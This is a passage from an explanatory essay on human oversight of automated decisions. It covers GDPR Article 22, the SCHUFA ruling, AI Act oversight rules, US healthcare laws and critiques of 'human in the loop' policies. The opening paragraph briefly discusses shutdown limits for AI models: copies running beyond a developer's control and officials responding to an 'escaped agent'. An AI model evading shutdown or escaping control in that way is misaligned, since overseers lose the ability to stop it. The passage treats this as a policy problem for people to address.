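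An off switch may not stop every copy of a model. Stan cites experts who point out that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers built these centres to keep working when one part fails, and that the developer may not control all of them. A developer also cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

A would-be autocrat could also abuse a government switch by threatening to shut down a company that criticised him, or by switching off a model because it refused his orders. One way to limit this would be to let several officials order a short stop but require a court to approve a longer one. Officials could then react quickly to an escaped agent without gaining permanent control over who may use AI.

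### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

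The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule by adding a person who only clicks to approve. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidance that calls for meaningful oversight by a person with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A bank had refused a woman credit after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

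The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that sent the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, the woman might have had no remedy, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA could say it hadn't decided anything. A company that automates an earlier step therefore can't escape Article 22 merely by putting a person after the software. A judge has to consider how far that person departs from the score, and companies have a motive to exaggerate how far they do.

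Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used for hiring, credit and welfare, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

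Together these rules cover most of the conditions for a refusal point, including authority. They don't set a minimum time per case or require a measured catch rate, and the Act exempts military systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

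US states have concentrated on particular professions. Khan reports that Washington passed a law in 2026 requiring a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. A Texas law from 2025 prohibits using algorithms to deny care but allows them for administrative support and fraud detection. The Texas law protects better against a doctor who approves the computer's denials without examining them, because there should be no such denials to approve. It also gives up any accuracy the software might have added, and a doctor working without software can still rush.

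Some proposals would give businesses a financial incentive to conduct cursory reviews. Khan found bills under which a business need not disclose that it used AI on a document, such as a healthcare document, if any person has reviewed it. An insurer could then use a 1.2-second glance to avoid telling patients that it used AI.

### Objections to requiring a human

Ben Green argued against rules requiring human oversight in a 2022 paper on 41 policies that govern how governments use algorithms. He wrote that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that promising it makes it easier for a government to adopt a system it should have rejected. Officials can answer every complaint about a faulty algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and that person gets the blame if the oversight fails.

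Crootof and colleagues criticise the reasoning behind the rules. Engineers have long listed what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" (MABA-MABA). Lawmakers fall into what the paper calls the MABA-MABA trap when they add a person to make up for an algorithm's weakness, as if the two sets of strengths would simply combine. But a person working with a machine behaves differently from a person working alone, as the students with the faulty flight aid did. The three co-authors say they generally disagree about how useful algorithms are, but they agree that lawmakers should decide what the person is for and then regulate the whole system, including its design and the person's working conditions.

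Defenders of human-oversight rules can reply that even a vague rule gives people something to enforce. The patients suing Cigna could point to a promise that a medical director would decide, and the judge let that part of their case continue. Their argument would have been weaker if the plan had openly said that a computer would decide. But they sued only after reporters obtained internal documents showing how little time doctors spent deciding, so the promise was of limited use until someone could measure how much review took place.

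Green's evidence is also mainly about catching errors and bias. A tired officer who misses nine out of ten frauds might still refuse to pay a militia that is burning villages, if she notices who she is paying. That is a good reason to keep some people who would be removed for failing accuracy tests, though it doesn't justify telling the public that they catch mistakes.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm in the first place, show with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and submit the case to public review, rather than remove people and leave the algorithms alone. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to automate, as EASA did for single-pilot flying. An agency eager to save money may produce weak evidence, so the testing should be independent. Even so, the proposal would have been a serious obstacle to Robodebt.

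Regulators already do some of this in other fields. Crootof and colleagues cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of successful rules for systems that combine people and machines. At US nuclear power plants, a reactor operator needs a personal licence and has to pass an operating test every year, which usually includes handling simulated faults. Nobody seems to require a similar test of doctors who review claims for insurers, although one at Cigna denied 121,000 claims in two months.
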